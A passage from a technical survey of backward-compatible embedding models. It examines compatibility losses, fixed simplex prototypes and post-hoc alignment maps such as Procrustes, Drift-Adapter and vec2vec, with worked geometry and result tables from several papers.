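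Zhou and colleagues claim only that compatibility limits the new model in some cases. The proof also relies on the strict criterion, which every practical method fails on some pairs. Under the empirical criterion, an encoder may move q away from x₁ if that helps enough other searches. The proof therefore doesn't settle whether the conflict matters in practice, but their experiments mostly show that it does.

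### Extra dimensions for new information

If the old space can't represent the difference between huskies and wolves, the new encoder can store it in an extra dimension. Suppose the new embeddings place huskies at (1, 0, 1) and wolves at (1, 0, −1). To search the old gallery, the software drops the third number and compares (1, 0) with the stored vectors, as before. To compare two new embeddings, it uses all three numbers, and the cosine between a husky and a wolf is 0.

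The extreme version is to run both encoders and join their outputs end to end. This is perfectly compatible and costs the new encoder nothing, but every query needs two encoders and the embeddings double in length. Zhou and colleagues want most of the benefit from one encoder and a few extra numbers. Simply adding 32 dimensions to the influence loss, with zeros in the old class vectors for the missing positions, brought no clear improvement. Their method, BT², sorts the information more deliberately. With 128 numbers in both the old and the independent new embeddings and 32 extra ones, it works like this:

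1. One part of the network's output, 128 numbers long, learns to imitate an independently trained new encoder. No influence loss applies to it.
2. A learned rotation turns this part so that 96 of its numbers hold what the old space can also express. The other 32 hold the rest.
3. A separate layer produces 32 numbers for features that only the old encoder used. A second learned rotation mixes them with the 96, and the resulting 128 numbers learn to match the old embedding.
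4. The final embedding consists of these 128 numbers followed by the remaining 32, for a total of 160.

Rotations preserve dot products, so the method loses nothing from step 1. BT² doubles the length of the imitation part, so the cosine similarity between two final embeddings is exactly 0.8 times the similarity in the imitation part plus 0.2 times the similarity in the part from the separate layer. The result therefore depends mostly on the new encoder's own similarity scores.

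Zhou and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photos. They trained the old encoder on 500 of its classes and the new one on all 1,000. The table gives the percentage of searches whose top result was correct for two new encoders. The first has the same design as the old one. The second is a vision transformer, a newer and stronger design, and had already been trained on a much larger photo set.

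| Training of the new encoder | Same design: old gallery | Same design: own gallery | Transformer: old gallery | Transformer: own gallery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (old encoder kept) | 43.1 | | 43.1 | |
| Independent | 0.1 | 67.9 | 0.0 | 78.0 |
| Influence loss | 41.3 | 63.7 | 41.1 | 74.8 |
| Influence loss, 32 more dimensions | 37.4 | 65.7 | 40.5 | 75.1 |
| Contrastive loss from the hot-refresh work | 39.0 | 65.6 | 43.5 | 72.5 |
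| BT² | 47.8 | 66.5 | 53.6 | 76.9 |

Here the influence loss lowers the new encoder's accuracy by three or four points and still fails the empirical criterion when the test counts only the top result, though it passes when the test counts the top five. Zhou and colleagues suspect this is because the loss encourages agreement with the old classifier, which links the new encoder to the old embeddings only indirectly. The contrastive loss from Zhang and colleagues' hot-refresh study also lowers the new encoder's accuracy.

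BT² passes on both designs and recovers about two thirds of the accuracy that the influence loss sacrificed. With 128 extra dimensions instead of 32, the transformer reached 77.8 on its own gallery, close to the independent version's 78.0. When the old model was a text encoder and the gallery contained images, BT² scored 11.4, narrowly failing to match the original pair's 11.7, though Zhou and colleagues call this result "rigorous backward compatibility". The embeddings grow by 32 numbers with each update, so Zhou and colleagues expect operators to backfill eventually and offer BT² as a way to delay backfilling.

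One of their experiments, which repeated the ImageNet test on a subset of 50,000 photos with five training runs for each compatible method, goes against the general pattern. The encoder trained with the influence loss scored 18.3 on its own gallery, with a standard deviation of 0.4, while the single independent encoder scored 17.8. With so little data, the old encoder may have helped the new one learn. The conflict probably matters most when the new encoder has plenty of data and has learned much more than the old one, which is also when an operator most wants to upgrade.

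### Image-and-text models and later evidence

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which place a picture close to its caption. Training a model like this from scratch with a compatibility loss is unrealistic, because CLIP's original training used 400 million image-caption pairs. Compatibility is also harder to achieve, because text queries encoded by the new model have to match image vectors from the old one. *Towards Cross-modal Backward-compatible Representation Learning for Vision-Language Models* (Jang and Lim, 2024) proposes a method for this case called XBT.

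XBT starts by training a small network, the projection, to turn the new model's text embeddings into the old model's. This training uses only captions, about 67 million, which are far easier to collect than matched image-caption pairs. Jang and Lim assume that image embeddings are arranged much like text embeddings, so they apply the same projection to images. They add random noise to the text embeddings during training to help the projection work on image embeddings too.

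They then fine-tune the new model on four million image-caption pairs so that matching pairs lie close together after the projection. This stage doesn't need the old model. It leaves the new model's original weights unchanged and trains small add-on matrices (a technique called LoRA) and a few extra inputs, with minor adjustments to the projection. Operators can avoid any permanent loss of accuracy, but only by removing these additions and backfilling with the unmodified new model.

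On nocaps, a set of 4,500 images with ten captions each, the old model found the right image for a caption 45.14% of the time. Jang and Lim first fine-tuned a larger CLIP model directly against the old embeddings, without the pretrained projection. Three versions of this did worse than the old model, at 41.60%, 43.40% and 43.48%, while XBT reached 48.02%. In finding the right caption for an image, the old model scored 71.38%, the best direct version 69.78% and XBT 75.02%.

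The adapted model also did better than the original new model when both sides used new embeddings, scoring 63.48 against 47.77 for caption queries. Much of this gain probably comes from the extra training on image-caption pairs rather than from compatibility training, so it may not contradict Zhou and colleagues. The direct versions, which failed the compatibility test, also beat the original new model on this measure, with scores between 48.92 and 56.18. A fair test would fine-tune the new model on the same four million pairs without the projection, but Jang and Lim's main tables don't include that comparison.

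*λ-Orthogonality Regularization for Compatible Representation Learning* (2025) fits a map to the old space after training. The new model's own retrieval score rose from 71.78 to 75.44 on one task and from 74.08 to 78.23 on another, but the map had also adapted to those tasks, so the figures don't isolate the effect of compatibility.

These two results show that the loss in accuracy is avoidable in practice, or at least that a gain from task-specific training can outweigh it, but they don't refute the idea that the conflict is built in. The limit on the old gallery is harder to overcome. On Flickr-31K, a larger set of 31,783 photos, XBT raised the score for caption queries on the old gallery from 21.54 to 22.38, while using new embeddings for both the queries and the gallery gave 39.59. The update gain was therefore about 5% for caption queries. It was 67% for image queries, but there the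 possible improvement was only three points.

Yang, Liu and Zhao (2026), in *VIBRA*, attribute this limit to the choice of target. If the new query vector exactly matches the old one for the same input, it produces the old ranking, mistakes included. They list XBT among the methods that inherit the old model's errors. Their own target is *relevance*, meaning the stored items a query should find, and they estimate it partly with other models. During training, they take a weighted average of the query vectors from the new model, the old model and a third model, and teach the new encoder to produce that average by itself.

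Averaging helps when the models make different mistakes. Suppose one model scores the right caption 0.1 below wrong caption A and 0.4 above wrong caption B, and another scores it 0.4 above A and 0.1 below B. Each model ranks a wrong caption first, but averaging their scores puts the right caption 0.15 above both wrong ones. Yang and colleagues report that VIBRA was the best compatible method in all 50 of their tests on image-and-text models. Its top result was right 6.5 percentage points more often than the old model's, on average. It also beat a method that runs both the old and the new encoder for every query, by an average of 2.3 points.

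The same analysis shows what a better query cannot fix. If all the models rank the same wrong caption above the right one, no weighting of the models can correct the mistake. And if the old encoder stored huskies and wolves as the same vector, every query is equally close to both, so only backfilling can separate them.

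## Can compatibility last through many updates?

Shen and colleagues tested whether compatibility survives a second update by training three face encoders. The first used a quarter of their data. The second used half the data and an influence loss (an extra term that makes new embeddings fit the old classifier) to make it compatible with the first. The third used all the data and an influence loss to make it compatible with the second, so its training did not involve the first directly. The table gives the search scores in percent.

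| Query encoder | First gallery | Second gallery |
|---|---|---|
| First | 22.57 | |
| Second | 39.00 | 56.07 |
| Third | 36.10 | 66.09 |

Every update passes the empirical criterion, and Shen and colleagues conclude that compatibility is transitive. But on the first gallery the third encoder does worse than the second, even though it was trained on twice as much data.

The paper understates how much the update gain falls from the second encoder to the third. It reports gains of 44.7% and 36.8% on the first gallery, but calculates both with the second encoder's ceiling of 59.34. By the paper's own definition, the third encoder's ceiling is 76.88, which lowers its gain to 24.9%.

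### How agreement weakens along a chain

Suppose the first encoder stores cats at 0° and dogs at 90°, and each update rotates the whole space by 20°. Cat queries from the second and third versions fall at 20° and 40°, closer to the stored cats than to the stored dogs, so the search still works. The fourth version's cat query falls at 60°, only 30° from the stored dogs, so the search returns a dog. Each version agrees well with the one before it, but no influence loss in the chain penalises the total rotation.

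In a space with hundreds of dimensions, successive errors are unlikely to point the same way. If each error is at right angles to all the others, the cosines multiply, so agreement with the starting point still shrinks with every update. After nine updates of 20°, the cosine with the starting point is 0.94⁹ ≈ 0.57, an angle of about 55°, compared with 180° if every error pointed the same way.

Adding new classes also moves the old ones. In *CoReS*, Biondi and colleagues show this with a small network that places handwritten digits in two dimensions. They trained it on five digits, then added a sixth and continued training from the same weights. The old digits moved because a trainable classifier spreads its classes out to separate them. Five evenly spaced classes are 72° apart and six are 60° apart, so even the smallest rearrangement moves two of the old classes by 24°.

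### Class positions that never move

The alternative is to choose the class positions once, before training the first version, and never change them. Biondi and colleagues use the corners of a *d-simplex*, which is the shape formed by d + 1 points in d dimensions that are all equally far from each other. In two dimensions it is an equilateral triangle. Drawn as arrows from the centre, the three prototypes are 120° apart, for example:

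- cat at (0, 1)
- dog at (0.87, −0.5)
- a spare position at (−0.87, −0.5)

In three dimensions the shape is a tetrahedron with four prototypes. The prototypes always add up to zero, so the dot product of their sum with any one prototype gives 1 + d·c = 0, where d is the number of dimensions and c is the cosine between two different prototypes. Therefore c = −1/d. With 100 prototypes in 99 dimensions, c is about −0.01, so any two prototypes are nearly at right angles. No other arrangement of d + 1 directions puts the closest pair further apart.

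These prototypes replace the trainable class vectors in the ordinary classification loss. Training adjusts only the encoder, which learns to place each picture near the prototype of its class. Because the prototypes are fixed, the encoder can no longer rotate its embeddings freely, which is what makes independently trained encoders incompatible. With the scale of 5 used earlier, a cat embedding exactly on the cat prototype has a loss of 0.001. If the encoder rotated every embedding by 120°, cat embeddings would land on the dog prototype and the loss would be 7.5.

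Every version therefore learns the same positions, even if the developer has deleted all the earlier models. They only have to keep the list of which class belongs to which prototype. Errors also don't accumulate across updates. If each version places its cat embeddings within 10° of the cat prototype, then cat embeddings from any two versions are within 20° of each other.

The spare prototypes reserve space for classes added later. They count as wrong answers in the loss, so training pushes every embedding away from them. A trainable classifier can't reserve space this way because its spare class vectors have no images to attract them. These vectors collapse onto each other during training, according to a theoretical result cited in *Stationary Representations*.

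### From a conjecture to a theorem

In 2021, Biondi and colleagues argued for fixed positions but offered no proof that they produce compatibility. Their evidence was experimental. They trained every version from scratch on all the data so far, and compared the result with the influence loss:

| Test | Updates | Pairs of versions that pass, fixed prototypes | Pairs that pass, influence loss |
|---|---|---|---|
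| Small photos (CIFAR) | 4 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Small photos (CIFAR) | 9 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Pedestrians (Market-1501) | 2 | 1 | 0.3 |

On faces, fixed prototypes passed every comparison through four updates, while the influence loss first failed some after two. With nine updates, fixed prototypes passed only 58% of comparisons. This was probably in part because each update added only a tenth of the data, so neighbouring versions were almost equally good and small differences decided whether a comparison passed. The CIFAR encoders all started from the same random seed, which may have made them more compatible, and an outside developer would have to use that seed too.

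*Stationary Representations* (2024) gives a theorem that models each class as a ball of embeddings centred on its prototype and assumes that an update makes the ball smaller. The theorem compares average distances before and after the update. Distances within a class shrink, as the strict criterion requires, but distances between classes also shrink, when they should grow or stay the same. This happens because the average squared distance between points in two balls is the squared distance between the centres plus the spread of each ball, so making a ball smaller brings its points closer on average to those in other balls. The paper therefore claims only to approximate compatibility.

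The claim became stronger in June 2026, when Biondi, Pernici and colleagues (2026), in *A Stationary (and Therefore Compatible) Representation is All You Need*, replaced the balls with patches on the surface of a sphere and measured cosine distance. Both inequalities now hold on average. The paper checks them by simulation, but for cosine distance a short calculation is enough. Let m be the average cosine between a class's embeddings and its prototype, so m is close to 1 for a tight cluster. If the embeddings spread evenly around the prototype, and a picture's place in the new cluster doesn't depend on its place in the old one, the average distance between a new and an old embedding is

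1 − m_new · m_old · c,

where c is 1 for the same class and −1/d for different classes. The corresponding distance between two old embeddings is 1 − m_old² · c. If m rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the distance within a class falls from 0.36 to 0.28. With d = 99, the distance between classes rises from 1.0065 to 1.0073. Both changes go the right way, although the second is tiny.

### What the theorem leaves out

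Both inequalities depend on the assumption that clusters shrink. By the same formula, if m falls from 0.8 to 0.7, the distance within a class rises to 0.44, the distance between classes falls, and both inequalities fail. The assumption is reasonable when each version trains on all the old data and more, but doubtful when the encoder learns new classes and partly forgets old ones.

The theorem is also about averages, while the formal definition covers every pair of pictures, so the proof does not fully support the 2026 paper's title. For example, the old encoder might place two nearly identical photos of one cat at the same point, 37° from the cat prototype, so that the distance between them is 0. If the new encoder places one of them exactly on the prototype, its distance to the stored vector of the other becomes 0.2. Searches for this particular cat may then get worse even if searches for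 any cat improve.

The theorem doesn't cover classes that the old encoder never learned. Suppose the first version learned cats and dogs and placed foxes halfway between them, at (0.87, 0.5), and a user stored hundreds of fox photos. The next version learns foxes as a class and places them at the spare prototype, (−0.87, −0.5). This is exactly opposite the old position, so a fox query now ranks the stored foxes last. With 99 dimensions the two positions would be nearly at right angles, which is hardly better. Shen and colleagues' synthesised class vectors avoid this because they start from where the old encoder put the foxes. The published tests of fixed prototypes can't show the problem, since none of them involves searching for a class that the encoder has trained on.

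The simplex also takes more storage, because one with room for K classes needs K − 1 dimensions. In their largest face test, Biondi and colleagues reserved 22,000 positions, so each embedding had 21,999 numbers, against 768 for the competing methods. At four bytes per number, embeddings for a billion pictures would take up 88 terabytes instead of 3. Reserving too much room does little harm to the results, though. In a test with 100 real classes, the share of passing pairs was between 0.90 and 0.98 for 100 to 10,000 reserved positions, with no clear trend.

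### Continuing from the previous version

Training from scratch on all the data takes a lot of compute, and the old data may be gone. Many developers instead *fine-tune* the previous version, continuing its training on new data, perhaps with a few saved examples of the old classes. Fixed prototypes alone don't work well with fine-tuning.

Prototypes fix only the average position of a class. Black cats might lie to the left of the cat prototype in one version of the encoder and to the right in the next without changing the average. The classification loss would barely change either, and it is already low for the old classes when fine-tuning begins, so it does little to make the encoder preserve such details.

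Both the 2024 and the 2026 paper therefore add a *contrastive* term, which pulls each picture's new embedding towards the embedding that the previous version gave the same picture, and away from those of other pictures. The full objective is

L = λ · L(fixed classifier) + (1 − λ) · L(contrastive),

with λ = 0.1 in most of the tests, so the contrastive term has nine times the weight of the other. Biondi and colleagues varied λ on CIFAR with sixteen successive versions:

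| λ | Pairs of versions that pass | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (contrastive term only) | 0.96 | 43.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 47.56 |
| 0.25 | 0.28 | 48.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 48.65 |
| 1 (fixed classifier only) | 0.00 | 41.05 |

In this setting, nearly all of the compatibility comes from the contrastive term, which undercuts the claim in the paper's title that a stationary representation is all you need. The term also brings back the chain, because each version again trains against its predecessor. The 2026 paper includes a proof that the combined loss is equivalent to training under the compatibility constraints, but the proof relies on approximations, and the constraints cover only the previous version.

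The results are also sensitive to tuning. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.25 cuts the number of passing pairs by more than two thirds. A second setting controls how sharply the contrastive term separates similar pictures from dissimilar ones. The share of passing pairs is 0.35 when this setting is 1, 0.90 at 5 and 0.53 at 25. Biondi and colleagues used different settings for different datasets, and an operator would have to find new ones for each gallery.

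### Thirty-one versions

The longest published test in this line of work compares 31 versions, or 465 pairs. On CIFAR, the first version was trained on ten classes and each later version on three more, plus 20 saved pictures of each old class. The queries and the gallery came from ten other classes. Biondi and colleagues ran similar sequences on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photos of everyday objects and animals, and on photos of birds. The table shows the share of pairs that pass after 7 and after 31 versions.

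| Method | CIFAR, 7 | CIFAR, 31 | Tiny ImageNet, 7 | Tiny ImageNet, 31 | Birds, 7 | Birds, 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.00 | under 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Influence loss | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.00 | under 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| CVS | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Fixed prototypes, distance penalty (CL2R) | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
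| Fixed prototypes, contrastive term | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

CVS, a 2022 method, aligns each version with its predecessor and also tries to keep it consistent with all earlier versions. CL2R combines fixed prototypes with fine-tuning and penalises the distance between an image's new and previous embeddings. It nearly fails on Tiny ImageNet, so fixed prototypes alone don't guarantee a good result.

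The newest method is clearly the best of these, but half of its pairs fail on CIFAR after 31 versions. A user with photos from different years would find many of them harder to search than on the day the app encoded them. The method is also somewhat less accurate than some alternatives in the shorter sequences. It averaged 48.21% on CIFAR after seven versions, against 51.69% for CVS, and 41.50% on birds, against 45.15% for the influence loss.

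The comparison somewhat disadvantages the influence loss, which Shen and colleagues designed for training on all the old data. The bird test has only 588 queries, so the result of a single query can decide whether a close pair passes. The group that developed the fixed-prototype methods ran all of these tests and adapted its competitors' methods for fine-tuning.

### Replacing the model altogether

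Developers often stop improving their own encoder and switch to a better one from elsewhere. *Stationary Representations* introduced a test of compatibility across such switches. The researchers trained a network on 100 ImageNet classes, then fine-tuned it on CIFAR in a series of updates. Twice during the series, they replaced it with a network trained from scratch on more ImageNet classes, first 300 and then 600.

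With seven versions, combining fixed prototypes with the contrastive term passed the compatibility test on 95% of the version pairs and had an average accuracy of 68.13%. CL2R's method passed on 5% and averaged 56.58%. The influence loss and the other methods with trainable classifiers passed on none, with accuracies around 36%, because the replacement encoder had no connection to the gallery. With 31 versions, the best method passed on 65% of the pairs.

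It also handled changes of architecture. The researchers replaced the original network with one of a different design, then with a third whose natural output has 384 numbers instead of 512. The competing methods could not compare vectors of different lengths. With fixed prototypes, every network produces 1,023 numbers. After 31 versions, the best method passed the compatibility test on 58% of the pairs, with an average accuracy of 71.40%.

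The researchers simulated the replacement models that *Stationary Representations* describes as "pretrained elsewhere" by training the networks themselves, towards the same simplex. They gave the ImageNet classes prototypes from one end of the list and the CIFAR classes prototypes from the other, so that no two classes would share a position. A model downloaded from the internet has its own geometry and would fail on the old gallery just as an independently trained encoder does. The method could work for real downloads only if providers agreed on one simplex and one list of classes, or if the operator first retrained the download towards the operator's own simplex.

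The 2026 paper comes closer to the second option. In its large face test, DINOv3, a publicly available vision model, is fine-tuned towards the simplex on the faces of up to 10,575 people. Average accuracy rose after each of two replacements, while the methods with trainable classifiers lost accuracy. But the original model was the same each time, so the test doesn't show what happens when an operator moves from one provider's model to another's.

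The size of each update matters too. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the network. In the replacement test with 31 versions, the share of passing pairs was 0.65 at the chosen rate. At a rate 100 times higher, the share fell to 0.07 because the updates changed the embeddings too much. At a rate 100 times lower, it was 0.30, probably because the new versions had learned too little to beat the old ones. With 5 training pictures per class instead of 300, the share of passing pairs was 0.22, though average accuracy fell by less than six points.

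### Encoders trained without class labels

Fixed prototypes need a label for every training image, because the label determines the image's prototype. Many current encoders are trained without such labels. DINOv3 was trained on images alone, CLIP on images and captions, and text encoders are usually trained on pairs of related passages. Shen and colleagues' influence loss has a similar limitation.

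None of the experiments above tests a long sequence of encoders trained entirely without labels. In the face test, DINOv3 was pretrained without labels, but every version in the gallery was then fine-tuned with the names of the people in the photos. A developer could group unlabelled pictures into clusters and treat each cluster as a class. Those clusters would have to mean the same thing in every version, but a better encoder will probably group the pictures differently.

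The contrastive term needs no labels, only each picture and the previous version's embedding of it. Used alone in the sixteen-version test, it produced the highest share of passing pairs, 0.96, which suggests that a sequence of versions trained without labels might work. But the test used one small dataset, accuracy was 4.6 points lower than with the mixed loss, and the contrastive term alone ties each version only to its predecessor.

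The need for labels is also a problem for an AI agent's stored goals. If "valve shut" were a labelled class, its prototype would be a goal vector that stays fixed in every version. But an engineer who photographs a valve and stores the embedding usually has no such class. As with the stored foxes, a later version that learns about valves may then embed them somewhere else. This is an inference from the geometry, since the experiments cover only image search.

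## Can a learned map connect two encoders after training?

All the methods so far change how developers train the new encoder. Operators who use an encoder through an API, or download a finished one, can't do that. They can still run a sample of items through the new encoder, pair the results with the old vectors of the same items, and fit an alignment map from one space to the other. Fitting the map takes between a few seconds and a few hours, requires only vectors, and leaves both encoders unchanged.

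### Two directions

A *backward map* moves each new query embedding into the old space, so the software can search the old gallery through the old index with only a small extra calculation per query. Old reward heads also take vectors from the old space as input, so a backward map could in principle work for them too.

A *forward map* moves the stored vectors into the new space instead. The operator has to convert the whole gallery and rebuild the index, but converting a vector takes far less computation than running the new encoder on the original photo. Vectors from new queries and newly added photos then need no conversion.

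If the map is a rotation R, both directions give the same search results, because

(Rq) · x = q · (Rᵀx)

and Rᵀ is the exact reverse of R. Rotating the query q forwards gives the same score as rotating the stored vector x backwards. Other maps lack this symmetry, so developers fit each direction separately.

Neither direction can restore information that the old encoder discarded, so huskies and wolves stored as one vector stay together.

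### The best rotation

In the cat-and-dog example, the new space was the old one rotated by 90 degrees, so the right map rotates it back. Finding the best rotation from paired samples is called the *orthogonal Procrustes problem*, which Peter Schönemann solved in 1966.

Let a_i be the old embedding of sample item i, and b_i its new embedding. The problem is to find the matrix R, with RᵀR = I, that minimises

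Σ |a_i − R b_i|².

Each term |a_i − R b_i|² expands to |a_i|² + |b_i|² − 2 a_i · R b_i, because R doesn't change the length of b_i. Only the last part depends on R, so the best R maximises Σ a_i · R b_i. This sum equals the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of RᵀM, where M = Σ a_i b_iᵀ.

A *singular value decomposition* writes any matrix as M = UDVᵀ. Here U and V preserve lengths, as R does, and D is zero except for non-negative numbers σ_k on its diagonal. Substituting this gives

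trace(RᵀUDVᵀ) = trace(D VᵀRᵀU) = Σ σ_k Z_kk, where Z = VᵀRᵀU.

Z also preserves lengths, so none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is therefore largest when every Z_kk is 1. That makes Z the identity matrix, and so

R = UVᵀ.

For the cat, a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1). For the dog, a = (0, 1) and b = (−1, 0). The two products a bᵀ add up to a matrix M with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). M is already a rotation, so U = M, D and V are identity matrices, and R = M. This map sends (x, y) to (y, −x). It moves the new cat to (1, 0) and the new dog to (0, 1), their old positions. It also moves the new fox from (−0.6, 0.8) to its exact old position, (0.8, 0.6), although the fox was not one of the samples.

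The sample has to be large enough to determine R. The condition RᵀR = I allows reflections as well as rotations, and with only the cat in the sample, the reflection that swaps x and y fits exactly. But it sends the new dog to (0, −1), directly opposite the old one. In a space with 768 dimensions, the operator needs roughly 768 samples to determine R, and many more in practice because real pairs never match exactly.

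A rotation preserves every distance and angle between the new embeddings, so rotating them loses nothing. But if the old encoder placed all animals in a narrow cone and the new one spreads them out, no rotation can align the two sets of embeddings.

### Maps that can stretch and bend

An *affine map*, Wx + t, multiplies a vector x by any matrix W and adds a constant shift t, so it can stretch, shear and move the whole space. For 768-dimensional embeddings, W has 589,824 entries. A *low-rank* affine map replaces W with the product of two thin matrices. If each is 64 columns wide, for example, the map has only about 99,000 numbers in total, but its outputs vary along only 64 directions.

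A small neural map can treat different regions differently, for example by turning animals one way and buildings another. The one that Vejendla uses in *Drift-Adapter* is

x + W₂ f(W₁x + c₁) + c₂,

where f is a simple nonlinear function and the layer in the middle has 256 units. The map keeps the original vector and adds a learned correction.

Flexible maps can damage the new embeddings. A least-squares fit moves each new vector towards the old vector of the same item, so if the old encoder confused two breeds, the map learns to confuse them as well. *λ-Orthogonality Regularization for Compatible Representation Learning* proposes a compromise, an affine map with the penalty

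σ(α(‖WWᵀ − I‖ − λ)) · ‖WWᵀ − I‖.

‖WWᵀ − I‖ is zero when W is a rotation and grows as W departs from a rotation. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, switching the penalty on as the departure passes the threshold λ, and α controls how abrupt the switch is. With λ = 1 and α = 10, stretching one axis by a factor of 1.3 gives a departure of 0.69 and a penalty of only 0.03. Stretching it by a factor of 2 makes both 3.

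The paper illustrates this with two-dimensional embeddings of handwritten digits, where the old encoder had learned five digits and the new one all ten. The regularised map aligned the two spaces better than a strict rotation and distorted the new encoder's layout less than an unrestricted affine map.

### Converting the stored vectors

A forward map has an easier task in one respect, because its target is the better encoder. Embedding Converter, a 2025 method for text by Yoon and Arik, exploits this. According to Byun, it adds a term to the least-squares loss that trains the converted vectors to match the relative distances between the new encoder's vectors.

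*Forward Compatible Training for Large-Scale Embedding Retrieval Systems* (2021) deals with information the old encoder discarded by storing an extra vector, called *side information*, with each embedding. A separate model computes this vector when the item is first encoded, and the forward map later takes both vectors as input. If the old embedding can't separate huskies from wolves but the side information can, the map can still give them different embeddings.

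Side information raised the share of correct top results by 3.2 points on ImageNet, 1.0 on photos of places and 1.0 on faces. When both the queries and the gallery consisted of converted old vectors, the gains were 7.4, 2.1 and 3.2 points. Lengthening the ImageNet embedding to 256 numbers added only 0.2 points, so the benefit came from the content of the side information rather than the extra space. But the operator has to store this information before anyone knows what the next encoder will need, and Byun notes that such features are often unavailable in practice.

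Forward maps can also connect organisations that use different encoders. *FedBridge* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) fits one matrix per organisation, which converts its stored vectors into the space of whichever encoder the person searching has chosen. Fitting takes seconds and uses a small public dataset, so no one has to share private documents to produce the pairs.

### Maps without pairs

Pairs are usually easy to get, because the gallery already contains the old vector in each pair and the operator only has to run the new encoder on a sample of the source records. Vejendla's warning that the method can't work if the old encoder is no longer available therefore seems too pessimistic. Customers who lost access to text-embedding-004 could still have fitted a backward map if they had kept their documents.

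If the documents are gone too, there are no pairs of old and new vectors to train on. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a map is sometimes possible even then. The paper treats this as a security risk, because an attacker who steals a database of vectors could translate them into the space of a known encoder and recover information about the documents.

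The idea works because a set of points has a shape that can be matched without labels. In the old space, cat, fox and dog lie at 0, 37 and 90 degrees. In the new space, three unlabeled points lie at 90, 127 and 180 degrees. Only a 90-degree rotation lines up the two sets, which shows that the cat is the point at 90 degrees. If the fox lay exactly halfway between the cat and the dog, a mirror image would fit equally well, and the map could swap cats and dogs.

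Their method, vec2vec, trains small networks that carry the vectors of both encoders into a shared space and out again. The loss has several parts:

- Discriminators, like the one in Pan and colleagues' method, push the translated cloud towards the shape of the real one.
- A vector that goes into the shared space and back to its own space must return to where it started.
- A vector that goes to the other encoder's space and back must also return to where it started.
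- Translation must preserve the dot products between vectors.

Jha and colleagues trained each map on a million text passages per encoder, with no passages shared between the encoders. They translated 8,192 vectors at a time and checked whether the nearest real vector belonged to the same text. Across 20 combinations of five text encoders, it did for 82% to 100% of texts. Training was unstable, so they ran it several times and kept the best result. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) uses linear maps for the same task.

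Some encoders already agree without a map. The baseline, which compares the vectors directly, matched at least 99% of texts for every combination of GTE, Stella and E5. All three use the BERT design and probably started from the same pretrained weights, which would have fixed the orientation of the space before their training diverged. For the other combinations, the baseline matched almost no texts.

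The translated vectors themselves were only moderately accurate, with an average cosine of 0.74 to 0.92 to the real ones. Whether that is good enough depends on how close together the real vectors are. When translating from Granite to GTE, the average cosine was 0.85 (an angle of about 32 degrees) for both tweets and medical records, but the nearest vector was the right one for 95% of the tweets and only 8% of the medical records. Medical records presumably resemble each other much more, so the same error more often makes the wrong vector the nearest.

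This matters for any map, because developers usually fit maps by minimising the average distance to the target, and a map that works can have the same average distance as one that doesn't. It also matters for an agent with a stored goal. Here vec2vec has a further limit, because it learns the shape of a cloud from many vectors, and a robot with a single saved goal has only one.

### What Drift-Adapter's 95 to 99% measures

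Vejendla's experiments are the best-known evidence for backward maps. He replaced MiniLM, a small text encoder, with the larger MPNet on three text collections, and he replaced one version of CLIP with a larger version on images. He fitted each map on 20,000 pairs, 2% of a gallery of a million items. The neural map trained in about a minute on one GPU and added less than 10 microseconds to a query. The table shows each map's recall as a percentage of the recall after full re-embedding.

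| Test | No map | Procrustes | Low-rank affine | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, MiniLM to MPNet | 65.2 | 97.4 | 98.3 | 99.2 |
| Encyclopedia entries, MiniLM to MPNet | 58.9 | 96.8 | 97.9 | 99.0 |
| Emotional messages, MiniLM to MPNet | 72.3 | 95.3 | 96.7 | 98.4 |
| Images, smaller to larger CLIP | 63.5 | 94.2 | 96.1 | 97.8 |
| News, GloVe to MPNet | 21.3 | 58.7 | 63.2 | 71.5 |

GloVe is a much older method that averages one fixed vector per word, and the last row shows that maps work far less well when the encoders differ that much. Vejendla also found that 5,000 pairs were enough to exceed 97% on the news collection. The remaining errors mostly involved rare names and texts between two topics, such as articles about the business of sport. In an artificial test where half the classes had shifted differently from the other half, one map recovered 85% and two specialised maps recovered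 94%. He did not test chains of maps over several updates, which could accumulate errors as chains of compatibility losses do.

These percentages measure agreement with the new model. For each query, Vejendla counted as correct the ten items that the new model ranked highest in a fully re-embedded gallery, so a map scores 100% if it finds the same ten in the old gallery. Vejendla didn't use independent relevance judgments or report how the old model would have scored.

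Vejendla trained the maps to reproduce the old query embedding. A map that did this perfectly would return the old model's results, so a score of 99% would mean that the old and new models agree on almost every result. The upgrade would then hardly change the search, and there would have been little reason to make it.

Two details of the set-up also raise doubts. First, unmapped queries recovered 59% to 72% of the recall on the MiniLM galleries, whereas independently trained encoders normally give results near zero. It isn't clear how the software compared the two encoders' vectors, since MiniLM's have 384 numbers and MPNet's have 768. Second, the standard version of the news collection has only 120,000 training articles, so a gallery of a million drawn from it must contain each article about eight times. Repeated items make the test easier, because a search that finds one copy finds them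 all.

### The old model as the bar

*When the Bill Falls* applies a stricter test. The study covers sixteen pairs of encoders on a million web-search passages and on 45,773 Python functions, plus eleven pairs on Natural Questions, a set of user queries with answers from Wikipedia. Its comparison of maps uses fifteen of the first sixteen pairs, leaving out a control in which the old and new encoders are the same. It measures quality as the share of a query's known relevant documents that appear in the top ten results.

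The study mainly objects that earlier work compares maps with the new model. An operator can always keep using the old encoder for queries at no extra cost, so a map is worth installing only if it meets Shen and colleagues' empirical criterion and beats the old encoder.

In the upgrade from MiniLM to bge-base, the old model's recall is 0.8335 and the new model's is 0.8805, so a map must reach 94.7% of the new model's recall to match the old one. Procrustes reached 46.8%, and the best of five kinds of map reached 64%, a recall of about 0.56. Even with the best map, users would have lost about a third of the relevant results they got before the upgrade.

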